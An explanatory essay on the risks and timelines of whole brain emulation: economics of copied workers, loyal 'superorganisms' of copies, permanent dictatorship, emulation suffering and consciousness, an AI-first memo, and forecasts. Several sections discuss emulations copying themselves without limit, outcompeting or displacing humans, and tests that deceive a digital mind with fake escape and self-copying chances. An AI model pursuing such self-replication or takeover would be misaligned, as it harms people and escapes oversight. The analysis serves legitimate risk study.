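Early emulations would be much harder to steal. The chips running each one would have to exchange signals within a fraction of a millisecond, so a thief couldn't run a stolen copy across thousands of hacked home computers. The thief would have to take over most of a data centre, and its customers would quickly notice. This protection would fade as chips improved, which is another reason to think that developing emulations earlier would be safer.

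Eckersley and Sandberg argue that publishing the methods and code makes emulation safer if operators can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They see some reason to think security is achievable, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software.

Openness could plausibly prevent a single company or country from having emulations to itself, and let many people check the software for flaws. But a tentative 2014 forecast about computer security is a weak basis for publishing a project's methods, which can't be undone, when the project could wait and publish later. Publishing everything would also help AI developers, which is a reason for secrecy even if the computers are perfectly secure.

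### An economy of copied workers

Emulations could also displace people without theft or attack. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) predicted a sharp transition to a world dominated by emulations if they arrive before human-level AI. He expected wages to fall and total wealth to rise.

The fall in wages comes from ordinary supply and demand. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run a copy of a good accountant, and accountants earn $50. Each copy makes its owner $49 an hour, so this owner and others run more copies. Accountants' pay falls, and the extra demand for computing raises its price, until another copy earns only what it costs to run, perhaps $2 an hour. A biological accountant who needs more than that for food and rent can't earn a living from accounting, and the same thing happens in every job that emulations can do.

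The same mechanism produces rapid growth. It takes about 20 years to raise and train a person, but a factory can make the chips for a new worker whenever there is demand, and some of those workers can help build more factories. Shulman, citing Hanson, mentions an economy that doubles every few weeks or less. If it doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. Hanson said in a talk on *The Age of Em* that, if past trends continue, this period would last a year or two before something else replaced it.

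In Hanson's book, some biological people live on income from investments in emulation companies. They could do extremely well, since savings that kept pace with such an economy would also grow 4,000-fold in a year, but people without savings would have nothing to sell. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes Hanson's scenario as one in which these investors survive and everyone else dies out, and calls even this too optimistic. If emulations were much cleverer than people, they would presumably find a way to take the investment income too, and humanity would survive only if the emulations chose to support it.

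Hanson's partial answer is that emulations would need property rights to protect themselves from each other, so they would have a reason to preserve the legal system that also protects human investors. But laws have often protected one group's property and not another's, and emulations would be tempted to exclude investors who contributed nothing.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worries that competition could also destroy what is valuable about the emulations themselves. He describes two ways this could happen:

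- Emulations might find it cheaper to buy arithmetic, language or even decision-making from specialised modules than to do it themselves. Those who kept a whole human mind would lose out, like people who insist on growing their own vegetables. Eventually there might be a rich and technically brilliant society with nobody conscious in it.
- Emulations might stay conscious but give up almost everything that people enjoy, because those who never stopped working would outcompete those who made time for friendship, games or music.

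Bostrom argues that past progress is a poor guide, without claiming that either will happen. Incomes have been able to rise because people currently have far fewer children than they could support. But emulations could copy themselves almost instantly. If one emulation and all its copies doubled every week, there would be over four quadrillion after a year, so they would run out of computers long before then. No welfare system could guarantee them all an income, even in a very fast-growing economy.

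He is sceptical of the reply that play and art might survive because they show off ability, as a peacock's tail does. He thinks that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent these outcomes. Such a policy would require what he calls a singleton, a world with one decision-making power at the highest level, though this need not be a world government.

An economist who otherwise admires Hanson's work complained on Econlib (2016) that the reasoning in *The Age of Em* isn't very rigorous, even if one accepts emulation for the sake of argument. *Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?* objects more specifically that if copied workers could soon build a structure around the sun to collect its energy, they could change the world so much that today's economics might not apply to it. That makes Hanson's forecast less reliable without making emulation any safer.

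Physical limits are a better reason to doubt the speed. Chip factories and power stations take years to build today, and an economy couldn't keep doubling every month unless emulations cut this to weeks. Wages also wouldn't fall until a copy cost less to run than a person costs to employ, and the first emulations would cost far more. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. If so, people might still lose their jobs, but not because of emulations.

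### Groups made from one person

The emulations Hanson describes mostly look after their own interests, but Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies of one person might not. He calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, as worker bees do for a hive.

Such a group would have a big advantage in doing jobs. People are much more productive at some times than others, so an owner could save an emulation when it is most productive, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. Members of a superorganism wouldn't object to being deleted, as emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would. In a market where wages barely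 cover the cost of computing, even a small advantage could let these groups outbid all other emulations for computers.

Some people might readily accept deletion. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as soldiers accept the risk of death. A developer needs only a few such people, because it can copy them as often as it likes.

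Shulman's most alarming example is a standoff between two countries with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. If the inhabitants are ordinary people, each faces a 90% chance of death, which is a strong reason not to attack. If they are copies with saved backups and don't mind being deleted, the attacker loses mostly hardware. Growing from 10% back to full strength takes just over three doublings, so in an economy that doubled monthly the country could recover in less than four months. Nuclear deterrence works partly because leaders and soldiers don't want to die, and emulations like these would weaken it.

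The example assumes that enough computers and factories survive to run the backups. Hanson expects emulations to live in a few giant cities, and Scientific American points out that a few large bombs could then destroy the whole population. A country could store backups elsewhere fairly cheaply, but a spare set of data centres and power stations would be expensive. The people giving the orders might also be biological humans with no backups.

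In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values are harder to maintain than Shulman assumes. Evolution and human history have produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in nations, and even people who want the same thing often coordinate badly. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they've learned into one mind. If an owner keeps restarting them all from one version, they stay loyal but lose most of what makes workers improve. Hanson also thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to a limited lifespan without being devoted to anyone. He concludes that organisations might get somewhat larger, but that none would grow to cover the world.

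This argument is convincing for most of the economy, but less so for armies, police forces and prison guards, where a ruler may care much more about loyalty than about new ideas. Shulman's example also needs only one aggressive country to be organised this way.

Carboncopies rejects the idea that emulations are a threat. In *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, written for the organisation, Wong (2024) argues that a hundred clones of someone who doesn't understand calculus still don't understand it. Wong also argues that millions of copies would be expensive, that their power use and hardware purchases would reveal them, and that anyone who spent centuries plotting would get bored and do something more enjoyable.

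The points about cost and detection are good, at least for early emulations. But a thousand ordinary people can do much that one can't, and copies don't get bored if someone restarts them each morning. Wong also mostly imagines an emulation that turns against humanity, whereas in Shulman's examples the emulations can be perfectly obedient and the danger comes from whoever they obey.

### Permanent dictatorship and fixed values

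Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, the successors quarrel, or soldiers refuse to shoot. Emulation could remove all three causes. A ruler who became an emulation wouldn't age, and could staff the army, the police and the civil service with copies of one loyal person. Shulman suggests that if each copy worked only briefly before being replaced by a fresh one from the same saved state, its loyalties would never drift. There might be one such copy for each of the other residents, enough to watch everybody all the time.

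That would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. 80,000 Hours gives this as one of its main concerns about emulation, since people who don't age or die could lock in their values for a long time. The values needn't be cruel for this to be a disaster. If Europe's rulers had been able to fix their moral views permanently in 1700, slavery might still be legal, and many of them sincerely thought it acceptable.

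Constant restarting has a drawback for the ruler too, because guards who learn nothing are easier to fool. In the extreme case, a frozen emulation's values couldn't change at all, but it would forget a suspect's name within minutes. A regime could write down what its guards needed to know and give each fresh copy the notes, but its enemies would have as long as they liked to find a trick that worked on every copy.

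Shulman adds that the same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Two countries that distrust each other could form inspection teams of copies from both sides, let them look at anything, and then restore them to an earlier saved state so that they carried no secrets home. This would be valuable because the risk that inspectors are also spies makes many arms treaties hard to negotiate.

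Shulman concludes that superorganisms would make a singleton more likely, which would increase the risk of a permanent bad government and reduce the risk of the endless competition that Bostrom describes. Reducing one of the dangers in this section can therefore increase another. A world government would need a lot of power over emulations to stop them from copying themselves without limit, but if nobody had that power, the world would be more exposed to falling wages and disappearing leisure. Shulman suggests selecting, testing and educating the first emulations so that they are reasonably kind with whatever power they gain.

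### The suffering of emulations

If emulations can suffer, a world full of them could be terrible even if biological people did well. The problem would start with emulated animals, years before any human emulation. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. By that analogy, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says people should assume an emulated animal may be as conscious as the original and avoid causing it pain, possibly by giving it virtual painkillers.

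This precaution is sensible and not very expensive, since laboratories already follow rules for live animals. But replacing animal experiments with emulations, which supporters often describe as a benefit, might only move the suffering into a computer. A laboratory could also run the same painful experiment a million times at little extra cost.

Early human emulations would probably be worse off, because the first attempts at anything this complicated will have faults. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compared building conscious software to deliberately engineering infants with mental disabilities so that researchers could study them. No ethics committee should approve that, and Metzinger thinks the same applies to the software. Switching off a failed emulation may also be wrong. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's warning that if we are not allowed to let a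 human patient die, we are not allowed to switch off an equivalent emulation. A project could end up caring for a growing number of damaged emulations that it could neither cure nor ethically delete.

Commercial use could involve far more emulations. Shulman describes how a company might improve its workers by testing different training or software changes on thousands or millions of copies, keeping the best and deleting the rest. He expects most software changes to leave the emulations impaired or mentally ill. If they are conscious, this would be one of the worst things anyone has done, and the companies that did it most would have a competitive advantage.

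Researchers' good intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that the vulnerability of conscious emulations is a problem of designing institutions more than of individual ethics. Whoever controls an emulation's computer has complete power over it and can pause, copy or change it without its knowledge. Few people have ever had that much power over another person, and the usual protections, such as being able to leave or call for help, wouldn't apply unless someone built them in.

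### Keeping digital minds safe and treating them well

The obvious response to these dangers is to test emulations thoroughly and correct any bad tendencies before releasing them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that testing and correcting a being whose interests matter morally would easily involve serious wrongs. Their example is Emma, the emulation that the fictional company described earlier goes on to build.

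Emma starts as an average of thousands of scanned brains and goes through the equivalent of several million years of confused, dreamlike processing before she can think coherently. The company then tests her in virtual situations. It often lets her believe she has escaped into the real world, and offers her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It removes unwanted thoughts by making her anxious or afraid whenever she has them. To get more work out of her, it keeps resetting her to a state in which she believes she has just napped and returned from a good holiday.

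Bradley and Saad list ten kinds of wrong in this treatment, including deception, brainwashing, destruction and the infliction of suffering. They think there is a strong presumption against creating such a being and that developers should wait until they have solved these problems, though they don't claim it is impossible to make one safe ethically. They also reject creating one without the safety work.

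One stage of testing in the story takes about ten million years of Emma's time but less than two years of real time, which at human speed would require more than five million copies running at once. The argument doesn't depend on such extreme numbers, since deceiving and frightening one conscious person for a year would be bad enough.

A better reply is that Emma isn't a copy of anyone. A faithful copy of a well-chosen volunteer would start with coherent thoughts and decent values, so it would need much less correction, and the volunteer could agree to the tests beforehand. But the copy might change its mind once running, and some tests work only if the subject doesn't know about them. And if Schons is right, the first human models will be composites like Emma.

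The conflict also weakens the case for emulation as the safer route. Salamon's proposal for testing and resetting emulated researchers is close to what the company does to Emma. Operators who gave emulations the rights of an ordinary employee would lose much of that control and have to rely more on having copied someone trustworthy.

### Whether emulations would be conscious

All of this assumes that emulations would be conscious. The main doubt is whether consciousness depends on the pattern of activity in a brain or on the living tissue. If the pattern is enough, an accurate enough emulation would be conscious because it reproduces that pattern. If the tissue matters, a program might only describe a mind, as a weather model describes a storm without producing rain.

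Many philosophers and scientists find the first view more plausible. Neurons seem to affect each other through their signals, and it isn't obvious why signals that do the same job in a chip wouldn't produce experience too. But nobody has a theory of consciousness that most researchers accept. Asking the emulation wouldn't help, because it would have the same processes that make a person say "I am conscious", and would say so whether or not it was true. Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software can suffer, and no easy way to prove it.

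Doubt about whether emulations would be conscious doesn't make emulation safer overall, because a mistake in either direction could do enormous harm. If people wrongly assume that emulations feel nothing, they may create suffering on an unprecedented scale. They may also let emulations replace biological humans in the mistaken belief that emulations are conscious, leaving a world with no experience in it. Scientific American calls this second outcome the biggest risk of uploading. Sandberg's precaution deals only with the first mistake. Avoiding the second would mean limiting how far emulations can displace people until the question is settled, which might be very hard in an economy like the one Hanson describes.

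## The case that emulation would arrive after advanced AI and matter little

If advanced AI arrives first, many of the earlier arguments will matter little in practice. Emulation can't be the safer route to machine intelligence if someone has already built it another way, and copied workers are unlikely to take over an economy that AI already runs. The most detailed case for this view is the April 2026 memo on the LessWrong forum that also produced the estimate of one day.

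The memo's author is probably Damon Binder, a physicist by training who researches biosecurity for the funder Coefficient Giving. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*, an automated summary of the memo, gives the author's username as djbinder, and that user's profile closely matches Coefficient Giving's staff page *Damon Binder*. The author says the ideas are his own but that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which he polished less than the main text. Many of the memo's numbers come from those appendices, and some of those numbers are inconsistent with each other.

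Binder asks only whether emulations could reduce risk while advanced AI is arriving. He sets aside their moral status and any role they might have later.

### How long AI would need to build an emulation

Binder imagines that advanced AI arrives tomorrow and asks how soon it could help produce a human emulation. The AI could trace neurons at almost no cost and design much better experiments, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue.

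| Step | What takes the time | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons behave and change | each batch of laboratory-grown neurons matures for one to three months, and researchers need at least one batch to derive the rules and another to check them | 3–12 months |
| Testing on mice | researchers scan a mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour with a real one's, probably more than once | 2–4 months |
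| Scanning a human | chemical preparation alone takes several weeks, however many robots do the work | 2–4 months |

These steps mostly have to happen in order. Researchers can't learn much from an emulated mouse until they have at least a first version of the update rules, and it would be reckless to kill a volunteer before the mouse emulation worked. The estimates add up to between 7 and 20 months. Binder's own total is about six months if nearly everything goes right, presumably with some overlap between steps, and quite possibly more than 12. The memo's calculations don't really support the "several years" given in its summary.

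The lag could still be longer than he calculates. To find out whether an emulated mouse learns normally over three months, someone has to watch a real mouse for three months. A cautious team might also want to test monkeys before risking a person.

Scanning a human brain in two months would also take about 96,000 light-sheet microscopes, six times as many as a one-year scan, and manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Binder thinks factories could assemble the microscopes quickly because they are fairly simple. The parts would cost $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope, or roughly $5–10 billion in total, which fits his budget of about $10 billion. But suppliers of cameras, lasers and precision stages would have to expand production greatly, and the design is still hypothetical.

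Advanced AI might find ways around some of this. It can't make a neuron mature faster, but it could write much better programs for simulating the molecules inside one. Binder estimates that a useful simulation of a single synapse changing over minutes or hours would cost between $20,000 and $2 million if programmers adapted the existing software to run on AI chips, which nobody has done yet, and 10 to 100 times more on the ordinary processors the software uses now. A laboratory measurement costs $30 to $100. If AI made the simulations cheap enough, researchers might need only one batch of real neurons, to check the results.

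Binder is more sceptical that AI could invent a fundamentally faster scan. Describing each synapse takes perhaps 100 bits, so a brain's wiring amounts to about two petabytes of information, spread through 1.2 litres of tissue in features about 15 nanometres across. X-ray methods can image tissue at a resolution finer than 40 nanometres without slicing it, but only in samples tens of micrometres wide, and scanning a human brain at current speeds would take millions of years. Binder admits he hasn't tried very hard to think of what a superintelligence might do instead.

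A lag of about a year would be very short by the standards of neuroscience. It would matter only because AI would presumably keep improving quickly, so the first emulation would have to compete with systems much more capable than the ones that helped build it.

### What an emulation would cost to run

Binder's central estimate is that an emulation would need 20,000 H100 chips. At $2 an hour each, running it would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

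Twenty thousand chips are enough for an emulation only if modellers delete about half of the synapses. An uncompressed emulation that can learn would need about 62,500 chips to hold its five petabytes of data.

| Case | Chips | Cost per hour | Multiple of a $200 wage at human speed | Multiple at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most synapses deleted | 10,000 | $20,000 | 100 | 20 |
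| Central estimate | 20,000 | $40,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Pessimistic estimate | 40,000 | $80,000 | 400 | 80 |
| Five petabytes, uncompressed | 62,500 | $125,000 | 625 | 125 |

The last row seems the fairest for a faithful copy, since it keeps every synapse. Faster emulation might partly offset the extra cost, because each chip would have fewer neurons to update. Chips with more memory would reduce the number required, though each would presumably cost more to rent.

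Emulation looks much worse when compared with AI. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Binder also compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word memo. Using an AI model would cost less than ten cents, while using an emulation that took three hours would cost $120,000, over a million times as much. This comparison is fair only if the two memos are equally good, which they probably would be if AI can already do most human cognitive work.

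Falling chip prices would eventually make emulations competitive with human workers. At five times human speed, an emulation running on 20,000 chips would match a human wage of $200 an hour if each chip cost five cents an hour. If chip prices halved every two years, they would reach that level in about 11 years. But cheaper chips would make AI cheaper too. Binder thinks emulations will probably never compete with AI for ordinary work, because they would inherit the brain's inefficiencies and because AI is unlikely to stop improving just when it becomes able to build emulations.

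The price is a weaker objection if someone wants only a few emulations. Running one continuously for a year would cost about $350 million by the central estimate, or $1.1 billion without compression. A rich government could afford either. But the scan kills the volunteer, so the first copy would replace a person who was already doing the same thinking for a salary. The government would gain only the extra speed and any further copies.

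### Compressing an emulation into a smaller network

Developers of language models often train a small network to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. The same technique might make emulations affordable. Binder cites a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ operations a second could match the brain's cognitive work. Binder estimates that even an efficiently programmed emulation takes 300 to 1,000 times as many. A network that needed only 10¹⁵ would require at most 15 H100s for its calculations, at a total of $30 an hour, so successful distillation would easily make an emulation cheaper than a professional.

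How hard this would be depends on what data the small network can learn from. If the brain divides into fairly separate regions, engineers could train a separate network to reproduce the spikes of each one. They would have a huge amount of training data, because an emulation whose neurons fire once a second on average produces 86 billion spikes every second. If the regions are too interconnected to imitate separately, the small network would have to learn from what the emulation says and does. That would provide far less data, since someone talking produces only a few words a second.

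Binder guesses that engineers could distil a person's next few seconds of behaviour fairly cheaply. He is much less confident that they could distil how someone's memories and beliefs develop over years, because the small network might need training examples of that development. At five times human speed, a year of one emulation's life would take about ten weeks to generate and cost $70 million. A few such years would be affordable, but networks usually need many examples, and a thousand years would cost $70 billion. Producing this training data would also mean making a copied person live through those years.

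The bigger loss is that the result might no longer be an emulation, even though compression could solve the price problem. A network trained only on someone's behaviour is a simulation. It would have far better data than the language model trained on a diary, but the same weakness. A network trained region by region would keep some of the brain's internal organisation, so people would have more reason to trust it, but nobody knows how much more.

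### What people might still want emulations for

If AI can do ordinary work, emulations are useful only where someone specifically needs a human. Binder takes seriously the possible advantages that an emulation is a particular person and has human values from the start. He dismisses the idea that its known and limited abilities would be an advantage, since engineers could build limits into an AI more easily. He also sees little political value in adding emulations to oversight bodies when biological people with AI tools could do the job.

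The most common proposal is to copy trusted experts and run them fast while the world works out how to handle AI. Binder objects that the copies would come too late, cost too much and run only a few times faster than people. He adds that copying errors could leave them "effectively drunk or insane".

Salamon could reasonably reply to the objection about price that a few dozen copies might be enough, because she sees emulation as a temporary platform for building safe AI. Thirty copies of one brilliant researcher would cost about $10 billion a year and could do roughly 650 person-years of work in that time, even if they never slept. For the same money, a government could hire about 26,000 researchers at $200 an hour. The emulations would be worth the money only if the problem needed that particular person's ability or judgment, which is possible but hard to know beforehand. One sceptic adds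 online that people might ignore the emulated researchers' recommendations, as they already ignore the advice not to build dangerous AI.

A more ambitious plan is to make an emulation steadily smarter until it becomes a superintelligence with human values. TsviBT's essay *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* presents this as the main hope for a successful emulation. Binder thinks it would work only if everyone else agreed not to improve de novo AI, which would already be more capable and easier to improve. He also notes that taking antidepressants or changing a single amino acid in one enzyme can measurably alter how a person feels or thinks. Making someone far more intelligent would be a much bigger change, and its effects would be hard to interpret.

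Supporters could answer that researchers can save an emulation before each change, test it afterwards and restore the saved version if something goes wrong. That would help with obvious damage, but a slow change in values might not show up in tests, and the emulation might sincerely approve of each step. The ethical problems with Emma's treatment would also apply here.

Finally, researchers designing an AI might study an emulation as a working example of human values. This would take fewer copies. Binder replies that language models already contain a lot of information about human values, and that researchers can interview living people without killing them. If people's values differ a lot, one emulation wouldn't represent everyone, and more volunteers would have to die to be emulated.

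This is probably the use for which emulations would be hardest to replace. Surveys record what people think now, but many philosophers care more about what people would conclude after long, careful thought. Researchers could give identical copies of one person the same arguments in different orders and see whether they reached the same conclusion, which is impossible with biological people. But simulating months of reflection would depend heavily on the update rules, which are the part of emulation that scientists understand least. The results would also come too late for many of the decisions they were meant to inform.

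### Emulation during a pause on AI

All three uses look more promising if governments stop AI companies from building more capable systems. Binder thinks a worldwide pause is the most favourable case for emulation, and he doesn't see how emulations could matter without one.

But the pause would have to come at the right moment, because his estimate of roughly a year assumes that advanced AI does much of the research. If governments froze AI while it was too weak to help, emulation could still take decades. If they waited until it was strong enough, people would have to use a very capable system for neuroscience while preventing everyone from improving it. One online critic of plans to upload people by 2040 similarly argues that AI powerful enough to make such a plan work would probably make it irrelevant.

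Even during a well-timed pause, finishing sooner helps only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed first. Suppose it collapses at a constant rate h per month. The chance that it lasts at least T months is then e^(−hT). If emulation takes T months, finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance of arriving in time by

e^(−h(T−Δ)) − e^(−hT) = e^(−hT)(e^(hΔ) − 1) ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

The approximation works when hΔ is small. To find the collapse rate at which hurrying helps most, we set the derivative with respect to h to zero:

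Δe^(−hT)(1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T

Hurrying helps most when the average length of the pause equals T, the time it takes to build an emulation. The maximum gain is about Δ/(eT), where Δ is the speedup and e is roughly 2.718. Binder uses a speedup of 0.3 months and a building time of 12 months, so the maximum is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The table shows other cases.

| Average length of the pause | Chance it lasts 12 months | Gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner |
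|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% |

The extra nine days will probably make no difference, because a short pause is likely to collapse before the emulation is ready even with them, and a long one is likely to last until it is ready anyway.

### What a donation would buy

Binder's formula is sound, but nearly all of its inputs are guesses. To estimate the effect of a $100 million donation, he guesses how many months all emulation research done before advanced AI would save after it arrives, then multiplies that by the donation's share of the research. If advanced AI is five years away, for example, he guesses that the research would save one month and that the donation would account for 30% of it. He estimates that the donation would save roughly 0.3 months if advanced AI is three, five or ten years away, and 0.1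 months if it is 20 years away.

He then combines four numbers:

- a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle
- a 10% chance that countries could agree on a pause if so
- a 0.3% chance that the donation makes emulation arrive before the pause collapses (lower than 0.9%, because the pause probably won't have the ideal length)
- a reduction in existential risk of 10 percentage points if it does

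The first two factors give a 1% chance that a pause holds and emulations help. Multiplying all four gives a reduction in risk of 0.0003 percentage points for $100 million. That is about the same size as the harm from bringing AI forward by a day, calculated earlier from Beckstead's example, so the two effects roughly cancel. Neither estimate is reliable enough to tell which effect is larger.

Someone more hopeful could easily put the benefit about 45 times higher, at 0.014 points, by assuming a 50% chance that emulations would be useful, a 30% chance of a pause and the full 0.9%. Binder's estimate for small donations also looks too generous. He says that $10 million would save 0.15 months, half as much as $100 million would, and might therefore be worth giving. His own method of multiplying by shares gives only about 0.04 months.

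He gives more convincing reasons for doubting that a very large donation would help much. The field is tiny, and hiring people and building laboratories takes years, so he expects the money to have almost no useful effect if advanced AI arrives within five years. Schons' more ambitious proposal, published by Asimov Press, is a concerted effort to industrialise the whole process instead of leaving it to scattered academic laboratories. Binder accepts that spending on the scale of today's AI industry would bring emulation much closer, but he doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before advanced AI arrives.

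The model also leaves out benefits that don't depend on finishing an emulation. In his comment on *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes says that some brain maps would be valuable in themselves. If he is right, those maps might do much more good than anything in Binder's calculation.

Others reject Binder's assumptions about timing. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue that included Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses a proposal to speed up uploading. The organiser thought the proposal would be "huge if true" and found that few people knew about it. Some supporters of an indefinite pause also think uploaded people would probably be safer than AI built by machine learning, but disagree about how much this would help. One thinks uploads still wouldn't be safe enough to prevent a catastrophe and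 might only delay one by a few years.

A long pause that began before advanced AI would make emulation more important, but not necessarily make a donation today more valuable. Suppose the pause lasts 30 years on average and emulation takes 20 years without help from advanced AI. Emulation would then have about a 51% chance of arriving before the pause ended. Early research would also stay useful for longer, because no AI would soon redo it. But even if $100 million brought emulation forward by six months, the chance of arriving in time would rise by only about 0.9 percentage points. That is the same gain as in Binder's best case, because six months is the same fraction of 20 years as 0.3 months is of one year.

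## How soon a human emulation could arrive

The 20-year wait for a human emulation in the last example is near the optimistic end of the forecasts. Others range from the 2060s to 2125. The forecasters used very different methods, and they don't all define an emulation the same way.

### Sandberg's simulated futures

The most explicit forecast comes from the model that Sandberg built in 2014, which he also used to estimate the hardware overhang. In each of its 100,000 simulated futures, emulation arrives once computers, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, so the slowest of them sets the date. The program draws each date at random from ranges that Sandberg chose:

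- Computers are ready when a project can afford enough of them. The level of detail required is usually around electrophysiology, and the computing budget is between $1 million and $1 billion. Computing gets cheaper along an S-shaped curve fitted to past prices, and eventually levels off.
- Scanning on an industrial scale becomes a serious research goal at some point in the 30 years after 2014. Success then takes around 10 years, with a standard deviation of another 10.
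- Neuroscience starts at the same time as scanning but has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg saw no good way to predict how long it would take to turn a scan into a working model.

Assuming emulation arrives eventually, the result is a 2.4% chance that it arrives by 2040, 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080. In 20% of the futures it never arrives, because computers never become good enough.

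The arrival date depends heavily on how computer prices change. With a different set of historical prices, the median moved earlier, to 2059, but computers never became good enough in 51% of futures. Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that Sandberg's curves had prices approaching a permanent minimum by about 2040. When Sandberg tried a plain exponential, the median moved later, to 2115, even though an exponential has no minimum, because a single long-run rate of improvement misses how much faster computers improved after 2000. These are all defensible ways to extend a trend, and they give medians up to 56 years apart.

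Two things have changed since 2014. Computing looks like less of an obstacle, since large clusters may already be able to run an emulation, and this should bring the date closer. But industrial-scale research probably hasn't started, since Schons is still calling for someone to industrialise the field. If every start date was equally likely, there was a 40% chance that it would have started by now, so ruling out those early starts pushes the date back. It isn't obvious which change matters more.

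The model may also omit some of the technologies emulation needs. *Will We Hit a Wall?* (Alstott, 2014) argues that most emulation forecasts consider only a fraction of the required technologies, and that slow progress on one of the others could delay emulation. Suppose each technology independently has a 90% chance of being ready by 2060. The chance that all are ready is then 73% if emulation needs three and 35% if it needs ten. Progress in one field often helps another, so the real drop would be smaller, but a forecaster who overlooks several requirements will still be too optimistic.

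### Estimates from people who studied the technology

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They were most unsure whether engineers would develop tiny probes to collect data inside living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these two uncertainties. In the one they thought most likely, emulation exists by 2063 and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. The forecast partly depends on a technology that may not matter, since current mapping methods don't use such probes.

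Schons gives more specific dates in Asimov Press, based on trends and on dozens of conversations with experts.

| Brain | Cost | Date | Allowance for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | about $100 million | 2029 to 2034 | not given |
| Mouse | about $1 billion | 2030s | ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | tens of billions | late 2040s | ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

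He calls these estimates optimistic, and those for mice and humans assume success with the smaller brains. His allowances for error all make the dates later and the costs higher. The late 2040s is therefore better read as an early date than as his median. With the full allowance, a human emulation would arrive between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Zanichelli and colleagues also provide an interactive calculator, the Budget Guesstimator, for estimating what emulation projects would cost.

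A few people have discussed much shorter timelines. At a workshop in May 2023, Robert McIntyre suggested uploading a human within five years, which would mean by 2028. At the same workshop, according to Foresight Institute, David Dalrymple presented a plan for uploading people, assuming advanced AI was ten years away. He would combine expansion microscopy with antibody labels, and learn how structure relates to activity by studying organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory) and slices of human brain. AI would then help fill in missing values. Because he designed the plan to meet a deadline, it is weak evidence of how likely anyone is to meet it.

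### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Neuroscientists as a group expect a much longer wait. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The table shows the median answers.

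| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The later dates are imprecise, because participants had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Response rates were also low, at 12.1% among the memory researchers and 7.3% among the larger group, who mostly work on computational neuroscience. But the invitation didn't mention emulation, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts or sceptics were especially keen to take part. The survey closed before Google released PATHFINDER, so participants may have expected tracing to be slower than now seems likely.

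Forecasts on Metaculus, a public website, fall between those of Schons and the neuroscientists. By October 2025, 173 forecasters had answered its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), with an overall estimate of November 2073 and a range from 2042 to 2207. A smaller group expected an hour of the first emulation's subjective time to cost about $7,600, roughly a fifth of Binder's estimate, though their range was $138 to $381,000.

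*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that experts on digital minds also didn't expect emulation soon. One pointed to the Human Brain Project's failure to meet its goals. The experts thought emulation might never happen, and that if it did, it would probably be in the distant future or after advanced AI. They also noted that a catastrophe could prevent it.

### How the date depends on the definition

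Some of the disagreement is about what would count.

| Forecast | Date | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Schons | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | a generic human brain |
| Eth and colleagues | probably by 2063 | a copy with its memories and skills intact |
| Sandberg | 50% by 2064, if ever | a working one-to-one model of a scanned brain |
| Metaculus | 2073 | a human brain emulated in full |
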